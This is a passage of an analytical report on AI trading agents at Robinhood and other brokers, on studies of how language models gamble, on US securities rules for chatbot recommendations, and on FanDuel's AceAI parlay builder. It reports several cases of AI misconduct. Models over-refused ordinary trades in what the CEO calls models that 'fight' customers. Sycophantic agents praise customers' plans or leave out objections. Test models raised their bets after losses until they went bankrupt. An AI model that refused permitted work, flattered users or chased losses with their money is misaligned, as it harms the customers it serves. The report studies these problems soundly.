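A limit on the size of each trade does not limit the total cost of trading. In an invented example, a customer puts $1,700 in the account and limits each trade to $200, and each trade costs 0.1% in spreads. A Loop that trades once every morning makes about 21 trades a month, which cost $200 × 0.001 × 21 = $4.20. A Loop that makes 20 trades a night makes 420 a month, which cost $84, or almost 5% of the initial deposit. Both Loops stay within the $200 limit. A monthly cap on the number of trades, or on their total value, could restrict the second Loop without affecting the first.

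Confirmation would also catch the busy Loop, but it would wake the customer 20 times a night. People who want a Loop are therefore the most likely to go without confirmation. Liquid's Co-Invest doesn't give customers this choice, because it requires a tap for every order.

### Who uses the agents, and what the numbers leave out

The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. The number of people with such accounts passed 100,000 by the end of July and 150,000 by late September, still only about one customer in 200. These figures all date from the general release or earlier, so they cover people who were willing to connect two pieces of software by hand.

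In the newest figures, from 27 October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that agent accounts held more than $250 million and that their use was accelerating, according to a Chinese version of the earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is an average of around $1,700 or less across at least 150,000 accounts, and about $1 in every $1,600 of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood.

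Most of these customers seem to be experimenting. A Robinhood executive, Abhishek Fatehpuria, told The Information that some used their agents mainly for research, while others compared an agent's results with their own or set several agents against each other. In Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), he also mentioned customers rebalancing their portfolios. The contests are worth watching because some customers are now making a game of trading themselves, after Robinhood removed the confetti from its app in 2021.

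It is unclear how often the agents trade. Roberts reports nearly 30 million transactions a day in late September, but that total may well include requests for prices and account data. Divided among 150,000 accounts, it would be about 200 a day each, or one every two minutes of the regular trading day. The most active inexperienced customer in the Massachusetts complaint averaged 92 trades a day. It is hard to believe that accounts this small, many of them used for research, complete 200.

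These figures also don't measure whether customers are making or losing money. When an analyst asked about this in July, Tenev replied that customers typically put in a relatively small amount and were building complex strategies (Robinhood, 2026, transcript). He gave no figures for their performance.

Robinhood could find out whether its agents lead customers to take more risk. It promised in its launch statement that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Those records, put in chronological order and matched with each customer's trading before they had an agent, would be better evidence on this question than any experiment described so far. They would still need careful interpretation, because people who sign up for a trading agent may have been about to trade more anyway.

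### What Robinhood gains

Robinhood collects its rebate on an agent's orders as it does on a person's, though perhaps at a lower rate. Market makers pay for retail orders because they rarely signal where a price is heading. If agents react to news faster than people do, their orders will be less profitable to fill, and market makers may pay less for them. Market makers could pay more for orders from agents with predictable strategies. The Information describes both possibilities and says Robinhood can earn more even with smaller rebates if agents increase total trading.

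Customers and their AI providers used to bear the cost of running the models. For the general release, Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and charging the standard rate for the other models. Executives told Roberts that most transactions would cost a negligible amount. A free model makes an agent cheap to try, but it also removes one of the few costs that would have discouraged customers from running a Loop more often.

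### Coinbase, eToro and Public

Robinhood wasn't the first to offer trading agents. The broker Public began releasing its own on 31 March 2026, and Coinbase followed on 11 June with Coinbase for Agents, which focuses on crypto, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). eToro, a trading platform, also lets customers connect agents through MCP. When Roberts compared these firms in September, Robinhood was the only broker offering an agent to non-technical customers on a large scale.

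Crypto suits this kind of software especially well, which is a reason to worry more about its use there. The main US stock exchanges close every evening and at weekends, so a share-trading Loop has to pause or move to a thinner market, while crypto trades around the clock. A Coinbase customer's agent can trade at four in the morning on a Sunday, in assets whose prices can move a long way within a few hours.

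Robinhood also plans to offer round-the-clock share trading later in 2026, and it has introduced perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price, have no expiry date and trade continuously. In 金融界's version of the October call, Tenev also says that agent use seems to grow faster as Robinhood adds more kinds of asset.

### How delegation could raise or lower risk

No published experiment compares customers who delegate their trades with similar customers who don't, so any argument about the effects of delegating has to rest on what the product does.

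The most likely change is that customers will trade more often. Boredom, work and sleep have always limited how much an ordinary investor can trade, and a Loop removes those limits. Trades may also become more complex. A customer who couldn't have designed an options strategy can now ask for one in a sentence, without having to know how much it could lose. Robinhood's old approval bots mistakenly let unsuitable customers trade options, but with an agent, even a customer who passed every check could end up holding a position they can't explain.

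Customers may also feel losses less when an agent made the trade, because they may not see the loss as their own mistake. They may then leave a bad strategy running, but may also be less tempted to try to win the money back.

The notifications are an odd safeguard, since push notifications increased trading in the British experiment. Robinhood's only report what an agent has already done, so they may not have the same effect. Still, a customer who is notified of every trade will think about the market more often than one who checks it once a week.

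Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or do worse than the market. That is the case for delegating trades to an agent. A customer could write rules while calm, such as keeping no more than a tenth of the account in one company, and the agent would apply them when the customer was not calm enough to. It could also rebalance a portfolio that the customer had neglected for years. But the rules hold only until the customer changes them, which takes one message.

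The effect depends heavily on what the agent replaces. A cautious set of rules would reduce risk for someone who had been day-trading options. Someone who held two index funds and rarely opened the app has much less to gain, and an overnight Loop would turn them into an active trader.

### Models that "fight" the customer

An agent can also lower risk by declining to trade, and some of the models connected to Robinhood did. According to Robinhood's transcript of the July call, Tenev said the product was awkward to use because customers had to connect two apps and because the models weren't familiar with trading. "Sometimes they'll fight you", he said, and customers had to work hard to get what they wanted. He said the company was working on both problems.

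A model that refuses to buy $200 of an index fund protects nobody, and a customer who has made a decision is entitled to a tool that works, so it would be unfair to read Tenev's comments as a plan to remove a safety feature. But a refusal is useful when the customer is about to put the rent into expiring options. Tenev gave no sign of distinguishing that case from one where the model hesitates because it doesn't recognise the task. A team that measured its success by how rarely the model refused would eliminate both kinds of refusal.

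The remark shows that a firm paid per trade regards reluctance to trade as a defect. This is some of the most direct evidence available for the first step of the suspected mechanism, in which a firm's interest in customer activity shapes what its agent does. What Robinhood then changed is unclear from the remark. OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, so Robinhood probably influences the agent mainly through its choice of model, its instructions and the tools it provides.

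A neater solution would be for the agent to place the order and state its objection once. That preserves the customer's choice and tells them why the model has doubts. A sycophantic agent, trained to please, would be the most likely to leave the objection out.

### What models do with their own stake

If an agent is going to trade unsupervised, it helps to know how language models handle money. Two studies have tested this by giving models a balance and a slot machine to play.

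Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. A bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid back three times the stake if it won. The best strategy was to stop immediately, because betting led to an average loss of 10 cents per dollar (0.3 × 3 = 0.9).

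Every bet was $10 in half the games, while in the other half the model chose any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the prompt, using 32 combinations of five additions, such as information about the odds or a request to set a target balance. Each model played 3,200 games.

With fixed bets, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When models could choose how much to bet, the rate rose for every model, to between 5% and 72%. After a single loss, the share of their remaining money that these models bet rose by 58% on average. With fixed bets it rose by 10%, only because $10 is a larger share of a $90 balance than of a $100 balance.

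Variable betting allows bigger bets as well as more choice, so the researchers separated the two. Llama 3.1 8B played under four rules that gave it progressively more freedom:

| Rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a stake of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks again each round, up to $100 | 80% |

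Raising the maximum made little difference, but letting the model choose again after a loss made a huge difference. Some of that gap arises because the model usually quit after its first loss when the stake was fixed, perhaps because betting $70 out of $100 looks obviously reckless. When it could choose smaller bets, it kept playing for about 16 rounds, which was long enough to lose everything.

GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, but less strongly. When it could bet up to $70, its average bet was only $15 to $20, yet it went bankrupt more often than when it had to bet exactly $70 each time. This is directly relevant to Robinhood's size limit, which caps the size of each trade but lets the agent decide what to do after a loss.

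In another game, models chose between leaving and three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt asked a model to set its own goal, about 36% of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 19% otherwise. The goals didn't work as stopping points, because models raised their target during play in nearly half of these games. An instruction to maximise the final balance neither helped nor hurt in this game, but in the slot-machine tests an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between variable and fixed betting.

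Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that the models have cravings. For two of the models, they could partly predict from internal activity what share of its balance the model was about to bet. The predictions explained between 7% and 27% of the variation, which is too little for a broker to use them as a warning system.

The other study, *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), examines how a model gambles when it is told whose money it is playing with. GPT-4.1 played three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Every win paid double the stake. One machine paid out half the time, which breaks even on average, and another paid out 35% of the time. The third machine's chance of paying out started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model didn't know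 the odds and could play for up to 50 rounds.

| Persona | Starting balance | Instruction | Average rounds | Average bet as a share of starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 | 4.5% |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve the situation | 37.4 | 13.5% |

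The round count includes the decision to stop, so the rich persona placed almost no bets. The poor persona reached the 50-round limit in at least half of its sessions.

Dubedy connects this to prospect theory, a model of decision-making in which people who see themselves as losing take more risks. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 followed its instructions, which were to avoid risk as one persona and to take it as another. The starting balances also differed by a factor of 200, so the experiment can't separate the effects of wealth and instructions.

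The more useful result is that the model learned little. When it played the poor persona, its rating of the risk stayed almost flat over 50 rounds. It also barely distinguished the fair machine from the one that paid 35% of the time, scoring their fairness at 60 and 54 out of 100. If a customer in a hopeful mood tells an agent once to take some chances, the agent may not become any more careful after months of losses.

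### Whose risk it is, and which models

Neither study involved customers. Both examined the agent's own choices, so the results can't show that an agent makes people want more risk. But when a customer delegates trading, the agent bets with the customer's savings. Trust then matters only once, when the customer hands over control. The later steps in the suspected mechanism, where a trade seems safer and the customer therefore makes it, no longer apply. The account could become steadily riskier even if a survey found no change in the customer's appetite for risk.

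The findings may not describe the models that Robinhood offers. All seven models in the two studies are older, several are small, and Lee and colleagues leave the most capable models to future work. Results for the six models they tested ranged from 5% to 72%, so it is risky to guess how another would behave. A newer model should easily work out that a bet returning 90 cents on the dollar is a bad one, but it may still take such a bet after a run of losses, with a customer's target to hit.

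Shares differ from slot machines too. They have tended to rise over the long run, so quitting at once is usually the wrong strategy, and an agent that buys more after a fall may be right. Options, short-term crypto trading and event contracts are the closest match to slot machines, since their costs can outweigh any gain. Dubedy's whole experiment took 6,950 decisions from one model, so Robinhood could run something similar at little cost on each model before adding it to the menu.

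### "Like asking a friend"

Robinhood holds that hosting an agent isn't giving financial advice. Roberts reports that the company likens a customer who follows an agent's suggestion to one who asked the internet or a friend. In its May disclosures, Robinhood stated that it did not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents, and that customers bore all the risk of the orders they placed.

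This description was reasonable for the May product, where customers brought their own software, but it fits the September product less well. Robinhood now selects the models customers can choose from, offers one of them for free, designs the Loops and supplies the data. Whether any of this turns an agent's suggestion into a recommendation depends on US securities law.

On 23 June, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent 13 questions about agents to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. According to Finder, they argued that platforms could sidestep the usual investor protections by calling agents third-party tools. They also worried that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades at once, and they urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour.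 They asked for answers by 31 July, two months before Robinhood's general release made agents available to customers unfamiliar with MCP.

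## US securities rules applied to a chatbot

Whether Robinhood's comparison with asking a friend is valid under US law depends mostly on whether the chatbot's answers count as "recommendations". When customers choose their own trades, the broker's main duties are to carry them out honestly and on good terms. When the broker recommends a trade, Regulation Best Interest also requires the broker to have a good reason to believe that it suits that customer. The SEC adopted the rule in 2019, years before brokers gave customers language models to talk to.

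### When a message becomes a recommendation

Regulation Best Interest doesn't define "recommendation". The SEC (2019) decided that a bright-line definition wouldn't work and that whether a message qualifies should depend on the facts of each case. The factors include whether the message "reasonably could be viewed as a 'call to action'" and whether it would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a message is tailored to an individual customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

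Here is how the test might apply to four invented messages about Calder, a fictional chip maker:

| Message | What bears on the test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Calder closed at $35 today, down 4%." | Names a share but suggests nothing | Not a recommendation |
| "Calder is one of this week's most-bought shares." | Might influence people to buy, but goes to everyone | Disputed |
| "You like chip makers, and Calder is 12% cheaper than last week. Investors like you are buying." | Fits the customer and hints at a trade | Probably a recommendation |
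| "This suits you. Shall I buy it?" | Fits the customer and offers to place the order | Almost certainly a recommendation |

The second message resembles Robinhood's lists of popular shares, and Massachusetts never got to settle the legal status of those lists. In September 2021, SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee said that the rule's test could cover nudges from trading apps, especially if they are tailored, according to InvestmentNews' *Regulators* (2021). In *A Case for Regulating Gamified Investing*, Schloneger reads the law as it stood more narrowly and says that game-like features don't count as recommendations, but thinks they should.

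In *Riling Up as Recommendation*, Studdard proposes a broader test that would judge a prompt by its effect. Studdard argues that a broker that has researched which prompts make customers trade can hardly deny that those prompts are recommendations. The test is attractive for agents because a firm can easily measure how many orders follow each kind of reply. But it needs a limit, since a faster app or a lower fee also makes people trade more without recommending anything. Studdard adds that brokers' contracts send disputes to private arbitrators, which leaves courts few chances to set a precedent.

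An agent is more likely than a list to fall under Regulation Best Interest because it readily tailors its responses to each customer. Customers often speak first, and the rule doesn't cover trades they choose for themselves. But the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020) says that when a customer discusses a planned trade with a broker, the rule applies if the broker's side of the discussion amounts to a recommendation. The document gives the SEC staff's views and has no legal force. Under this reading, if a customer asks "Should I buy Calder?" and an agent replies "Yes, it's a great moment," the rule could apply.

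Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose the customer writes "I'm putting $500 into Calder" and the agent answers "Great instinct!" The broker would argue that the customer had already decided, while the customer's lawyer would argue that the praise helped turn a plan into a purchase. Much of what a sycophantic agent does is similarly hard to classify, because the agent endorses the customer's ideas instead of proposing its own.

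A message can also be a recommendation without naming any share. The SEC's staff treat advice to open an account with margin or options trading as a recommendation, so a chatbot message such as "You're ready for options, shall I switch them on?" would probably be one.

### What the broker then owes the customer

The eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the binding text, requires a broker to disclose in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, the important facts about its fees, the limits of its service and its conflicts of interest. Under the duty of care, the broker must understand the risks and costs of the trade and have a reasonable basis for believing it is in this customer's best interest.

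In making that judgement, a broker must consider the customer's age, finances, need for ready cash, time horizon and risk tolerance, among other things. The models in *One Size Fits None* relied mainly on stated risk tolerance, so a broker that passed on unchecked suggestions from similar models would struggle to meet the duty.

Brokers must also consider recommended trades as a series. If an agent suggested a $1,000 trade 20 times a month to a customer with $2,000 in the account, and each trade cost 0.1%, a customer who made them all would pay $20 a month, or $240 a year. The account would have to grow by 12% a year just to cover that. Each suggestion might look reasonable alone, but the series would be hard to defend. The duty covers only recommended trades, so it wouldn't count extra trades that customers thought of themselves, even if they did so because the agent had got them into the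 habit of trading.

The rule allows a broker to recommend a product that is riskier, more expensive or more profitable for itself if the broker has good reason to think the product is best for the customer. The SEC originally said that a recommendation motivated predominantly by the broker's self-interest would break the rule, but removed that wording after many commenters objected. Evidence that a firm gave its chatbot a warm persona to sell more options would therefore not prove a violation by itself. The customer would still have to point to a recommendation that put the firm's interests first.

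The rule's treatment of conflicts of interest fits software badly. If a human broker earns a bonus for selling options, the firm must reduce the effect of that incentive. For the firm's own conflicts, disclosure is usually enough. A language model isn't a "natural person", in the rule's words, so a firm that trained its agent to maximise completed orders could argue that it only had to disclose this. Disclosure may do little good, since the warning in Hildebrand and Bergner's experiment had no clear effect.

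Firms must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling specific securities within a limited period. Rewarding a chatbot in training for selling a certain fund this month would resemble such a bonus, but the SEC justified the ban by the pressure these schemes put on human staff.

The SEC staff's answers say that if Regulation Best Interest applies, customers can't waive it. A statement that customers bear all the risk of an agent's trades therefore wouldn't remove the broker's duties. A more useful defence for the broker is that somebody else made the recommendation. In one of the staff's examples, a customer receives a recommendation from one broker and places the trade through another, and the rule covers the second broker only if it also recommended the trade. When a customer links their own copy of Claude to a brokerage account, the suggestion comes from a model made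 by a company that isn't a broker, so the rule might not apply to anyone.

### Brokers and investment advisers

Investment advisers sell advice as a service, and they owe their clients a fiduciary duty that generally covers the whole relationship. The duty includes monitoring as often as the client's interests require, within the scope of the agreed service. A broker's duty under Regulation Best Interest applies when the broker makes a recommendation and doesn't continue afterwards. If a broker's agent recommends Calder in March and the company loses its biggest customer in June, the broker has no duty to tell the client, but an adviser managing the same account probably would have one.

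When a broker agrees to monitor a customer's account, the SEC treats each agreed check that leads to no advice as an implicit recommendation to hold. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing; a spoken promise can create one, and so can the broker's conduct if it leads customers to reasonably expect monitoring. An agent that writes "Don't worry, I'll keep an eye on this for you" may therefore commit the firm to monitoring it hadn't planned.

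The same reasoning might also apply to a Robinhood Loop that checks the market every morning. Robinhood could respond that the customer set the instruction and that the broker had not agreed to anything.

In a separate 2019 interpretation, the SEC said that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account is acting as an adviser, while narrow or temporary discretion may be compatible with ordinary brokerage. An agent that buys $200 of Ford on request has almost no discretion, but one that looks for opportunities all night has a great deal. The legal question is whether that discretion belongs to the broker or to a tool the customer controls.

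State law may add a fiduciary duty. The SEC's 2019 release notes that courts have generally found brokers to be fiduciaries when they control a customer's assets or have a relationship of "trust and confidence" with the customer. If a firm designs a chatbot persona to win customers' trust, customers could cite its marketing as evidence of such a relationship.

### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

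In August 2021, the SEC asked for public comment on digital engagement practices. According to Schloneger, the features the SEC named included leaderboards, celebrations, notifications and chatbots.

Its answer came on 26 July 2023, when the commissioners voted 3–2 to propose a rule on predictive data analytics. The term covered technology that predicts, guides or optimises for investors' behaviour, and the proposal applied to both brokers and advisers. It would have covered their communications with investors even when they recommended nothing, so the argument over what counts as a recommendation would have mattered much less. Firms would have had to take three steps:

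1. **Identify conflicts:** Find any use of the technology that takes the firm's own interests into account.
2. **Test them:** Decide whether the conflict puts the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.
3. **Remove the effect:** Eliminate the conflict or neutralise it. Disclosure alone would not have been enough.

Suppose a broker tests a warm agent and a plain one with the same facts and products. Customers who talk to the warm agent place 12% more options orders, and the broker adopts it for that reason. This is a conflict because the firm's revenue influenced the choice. If the extra orders benefit the firm at customers' expense, the broker would have to return to the plain agent or change the warm one until the effect disappeared. Disclosing the conflict in its terms of service would not be enough.

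Trade groups for brokers, fund companies and advisers, including SIFMA and the Investment Adviser Association, opposed the proposal. They argued that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets and long-established investment models. They also objected that the proposal moved away from disclosure, on which US securities law has traditionally relied, and added duties to those under Regulation Best Interest and advisers' fiduciary duty. The two dissenting commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, shared many of these concerns. Supporters such as the campaign group Better Markets replied that customers can't protect themselves from a conflict of interest hidden in software just by reading about it.

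The complaint about breadth was fair, because a firm that had to check whether every calculation took its own interests into account might have withdrawn useful tools, including some that help customers diversify. The argument for relying on existing duties is weaker for an agent, because those duties depend heavily on whether the agent made a recommendation.

Both sides can cite an earlier case. In June 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank made money by lending that cash, and the SEC found that the companies had misled clients about the reason for holding it. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC needed no new rule to penalize the companies over software with a conflict of interest, which here had steered clients toward too little risk. But the case rested on misleading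 statements, and it would have been much harder to bring if the companies had honestly disclosed why they held the cash.

The SEC has also penalised firms for false claims about their use of AI. In March 2024, the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 over such claims. Neither case was about what a model had told a customer.

The proposal would almost certainly have covered a persona that the broker tuned to produce more orders. It would probably also have covered one tuned to keep people chatting, if longer chats led to more trading. The SEC meant to leave out chatbots that only handle basic customer service, such as resetting passwords.

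A persona trained on customer ratings is the difficult case because the agent could learn to encourage bad ideas even if the firm never considered its trading revenue. ChatGPT began encouraging bad ideas after OpenAI added users' ratings to its training. Reviewers who checked the training target for the firm's interests could miss this problem. They would be more likely to catch it by comparing how customers behave when they use a warm agent and when they use a plain one.

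The SEC, by then under a new chairman and with a Republican majority, withdrew the proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025. It did not rule on the objections. It said that it didn't intend to finish these rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. In their 2026 letter about agents, the House Democrats urged it to consider doing so.

### What FINRA requires and what it suggests

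Brokers must also follow FINRA's rules, which cover far more of a chatbot's conversation than the recommendation test does. FINRA publishes guidance too, and only some of what it has written about AI is binding:

| Document | Status | What it means for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2210, on communications | Binding | Replies must be fair and balanced, without false, exaggerated or promissory claims |
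| Rule 3110, on supervision | Binding | The firm needs written procedures for reviewing what the chatbot and customers write |
| SEC and FINRA recordkeeping rules | Binding | The firm must keep the records that these rules require of its communications |
| Regulatory Notice 24-09 | Guidance | Existing rules apply to generative AI, including other companies' tools |
| Annual oversight reports | Guidance | Suggested controls that firms may adopt |

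FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) states that it creates no new requirements. Most usefully for agents, it says a broker's duties apply whether the broker builds a tool or uses another company's, including AI features embedded in a product it already has. That makes it harder for a broker to disclaim responsibility for a model it hosts. The notice doesn't settle who is responsible when customers connect their own model.

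Rule 2210's fairness standard is probably the best existing protection against a one-sided agent. An agent that gave three accurate reasons why an option might pay off could still break the rule if it left out the risk of losing everything, because an omission can make a message misleading. FINRA adds in its answers to common questions that firms can't rely on a link to correct a message that is misleading on its face. The rule also restricts forecasts of investment performance, so an agent that promised "Calder will be back at $50 by spring" would likely violate it, whatever its tone.

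The supervision rules fit a chatbot less well. A sales script that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days counts as a retail communication, and if it promotes a product, a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it before use. A message to one customer is correspondence, which firms can review afterwards. A scripted greeting would therefore need approval, but most of a language model's replies probably wouldn't, because each goes to a single person. The instructions that create the persona aren't sent to customers, so a supervisor might have to approve the greeting without ever seeing them, even though they shape the agent's later replies.

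FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) comes closer to addressing the suspected link between incentives and risk. It warns that poorly designed reward functions, the scores a model learns to maximise, could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. It suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and replies, record which model version they used, decide where a person should check the model's work, and limit what agents can do.

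The testing FINRA describes covers areas such as privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. An agent could do well on all of these and still double the number of options orders customers place. FINRA doesn't suggest matching the agent's logs with customers' trades to check for this.

FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further on agents by suggesting safeguards, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

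Taken literally, the last suggestion would rule out Robinhood Agents, which are built to trade. FINRA may have been thinking mainly of agents that do a firm's internal work, which was the focus of most firms' AI projects a year earlier. These practices are suggestions, so a broker doesn't break a rule just by declining to follow one.

SEC examiners could test the binding duties before a court does. They plan new reviews of brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest over the coming year, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). They could ask a broker for its agent's conversations and check how the broker decides which ones contain recommendations.

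### Crypto and event contracts in the same chat

Regulation Best Interest covers only securities. Some crypto assets are securities, but bitcoin isn't, and event contracts generally fall under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. An agent could use the same sentence, "This suits you. Shall I buy it?", about four products and trigger the rule for only two of them:

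| Product | Main authorities | Does Regulation Best Interest apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An option on Calder's shares | SEC and FINRA | Yes |
| A share in a fund that holds bitcoin | SEC and FINRA | Yes |
| Bitcoin itself | State regulators, with the CFTC policing fraud | No |
| A contract that pays if Calder's new factory opens by June | CFTC | No |

The two bitcoin products expose a customer to almost the same price movements, so the difference in protection has little to do with risk. Customers may not notice the difference, because apps put the products side by side. PYMNTS reports that Liquid's Co-Invest offers shares, crypto and positions on the prediction market Polymarket in a single conversation. Robinhood sells crypto and event contracts through sister companies of its broker, so a customer can move from one set of rules to another without leaving the app.

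Fraud laws still bar an agent from deceiving people about these products, and firms that handle futures and event contracts for customers have to collect information about those customers and disclose the risks. But these duties don't amount to a general requirement to recommend only what is in the customer's best interest. An agent could accurately describe the risk of an event contract and then suggest one to somebody who can't afford to lose the money.

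FINRA's newest report has a section on event contracts, but Almazora describes its main focus as brokerage employees who might trade on inside information. The gap in the rules could also affect how firms design their agents. Because each options suggestion brings legal duties, a cautious compliance department might stop an agent from suggesting options but let it keep suggesting event contracts. This would reduce the broker's legal risk, but its customers could make more all-or-nothing bets.

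## FanDuel's AceAI: a chatbot that builds bets

FanDuel, a US sportsbook owned by Flutter, has a chatbot called AceAI that can turn a typed request into a parlay. Sports bets aren't securities, so Regulation Best Interest doesn't protect a customer who accepts one of these parlays.

### From basketball to the World Cup

According to FanDuel's *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026), written for the Massachusetts gambling regulator, AceAI finds statistics for customers' research and creates bet slips from requests in ordinary language. In Daily Racing Form's examples from the launch, a customer could ask how many points LeBron James scored in his last three games, or request a parlay that pays if Lamar Jackson scores a touchdown and Jayson Tatum makes at least six assists.

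Around early 2025, only about 1% of FanDuel's customers had access to AceAI, and it covered only the NFL and the NBA, the main US leagues for American football and basketball. FanDuel then prepared to add soccer for the World Cup, which began on 11 June 2026. By shortly before the tournament, AceAI had received 158,000 queries, according to Hello Rookie's *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries*.

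Hello Rookie promotes betting offers and gives no source for that number. Even if it is right, AceAI's total was lower than the 202,033 unique users FanDuel counted in Massachusetts alone in March 2026. Use may have grown since then. *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026) reports that FanDuel announced AI research tools across its sportsbook app for the new NFL season.

FanDuel told the Massachusetts regulator that AceAI is "specifically designed not to provide any bet guidance, recommendations, advice". That is easy to believe when a customer names both legs (the separate outcomes) of a parlay, but harder to maintain if the customer types "Build me a good parlay for tonight". AceAI would be recommending a bet if it picked the legs itself instead of asking which players the customer has in mind. FanDuel's statement describes its intent, and a regulator could check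 whether AceAI behaves as intended by sending it a few hundred similarly vague requests.

### What each extra leg costs

US sportsbooks often offer odds of −110 on an even chance, which means a customer stakes $110 to win $100. A winning customer gets back $210, or about $1.91 per dollar staked. Since half of these bets win, customers get back an average of about 95.5 cents per dollar, and the sportsbook keeps the remaining 4.5% or so as its hold.

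A parlay compounds the sportsbook's margin. When its legs have the same odds and are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chance of another, the formula is:

**average return on the parlay = (average return on one leg)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of legs**

| Legs at −110 | Chance of winning | Payout per $1 | Average return per $1 | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $1.91 | 95.5 cents | 4.5% |
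| 2 | 1 in 4 | $3.64 | 91.1 cents | 8.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | $6.96 | 87.0 cents | 13.0% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | $13.28 | 83.0 cents | 17.0% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | $176.45 | 68.9 cents | 31.1% |

A parlay can cost the customer less than separate bets. Four separate $10 bets at these odds lose $1.82 on average, while one $10 parlay on the same four outcomes loses $1.70. If the customer puts the whole $40 on parlays, the expected loss rises to $6.79. The effect of a parlay builder therefore depends on whether customers reduce their total stake when they switch from single bets.

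Parlays also make results much more uneven. Someone who places 20 four-leg parlays in a month has a 28% chance of losing every one, compared with about one in a million for 20 single bets. A long losing run gives a customer more occasions to chase losses, and a payout of 13 times the stake makes it seem that one win could recover everything.

### When one leg affects another

The Jackson and Tatum parlay combines two sports, so its legs are close to independent, but many parlays combine outcomes from one match. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, an overview of AI betting tools, illustrates AceAI with a bet that Argentina will win and Lionel Messi will score. These outcomes are correlated because a Messi goal makes an Argentine win more likely.

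Suppose Argentina has a 60% chance of winning and Messi has a 40% chance of scoring. If the outcomes were independent, both would happen 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). But if Argentina wins 80% of the matches in which Messi scores, the chance of both is 32% (0.4 × 0.8).

If the sportsbook priced each leg to return 95.5 cents on the dollar and multiplied the payouts, the parlay would pay about $3.80 per dollar. With a 32% chance of winning, the bet would return about $1.21 on average and the sportsbook would lose money, so it has to offer a lower payout for the combination. At $2.60, this two-leg bet would return 83 cents on average, giving the sportsbook a 17% hold, the same as on four independent legs at −110.

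Customers can't easily see that hold. They can check the price of a parlay with independent legs by multiplying the single-bet payouts and comparing the result. But when legs are correlated, they also need to estimate how often Argentina wins when Messi scores, and most customers don't have the sportsbook's estimate. Correlation can also make a combination less likely than multiplication suggests, such as a Messi goal in a match with very few goals. The 17% figure for four independent legs is therefore a poor guide to what a same-game parlay costs.

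### Accurate statistics and easier parlays

Correct statistics can still mislead customers about their chances. Suppose ten players each score in half of their matches. Each has a one-in-eight chance of having scored in all of the last three, so there is a 74% chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect recent record through luck alone. A customer who asks about all ten will probably find a player who looks more likely to score than they really are. The sportsbook has the same statistics when it sets the odds, so the customer has no advantage despite feeling more confident.

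Hello Rookie treats this confidence as the commercial reason for AceAI. It argues that bettors who use a research tool feel surer of their picks and are more likely to bet, and that quick answers could draw casual fans into matches they would otherwise skip. It has no betting data to support this, and reports that FanDuel hasn't disclosed how many queries lead to bets. But the argument closely matches the suspected mechanism, except that bettors trust the research rather than a persona.

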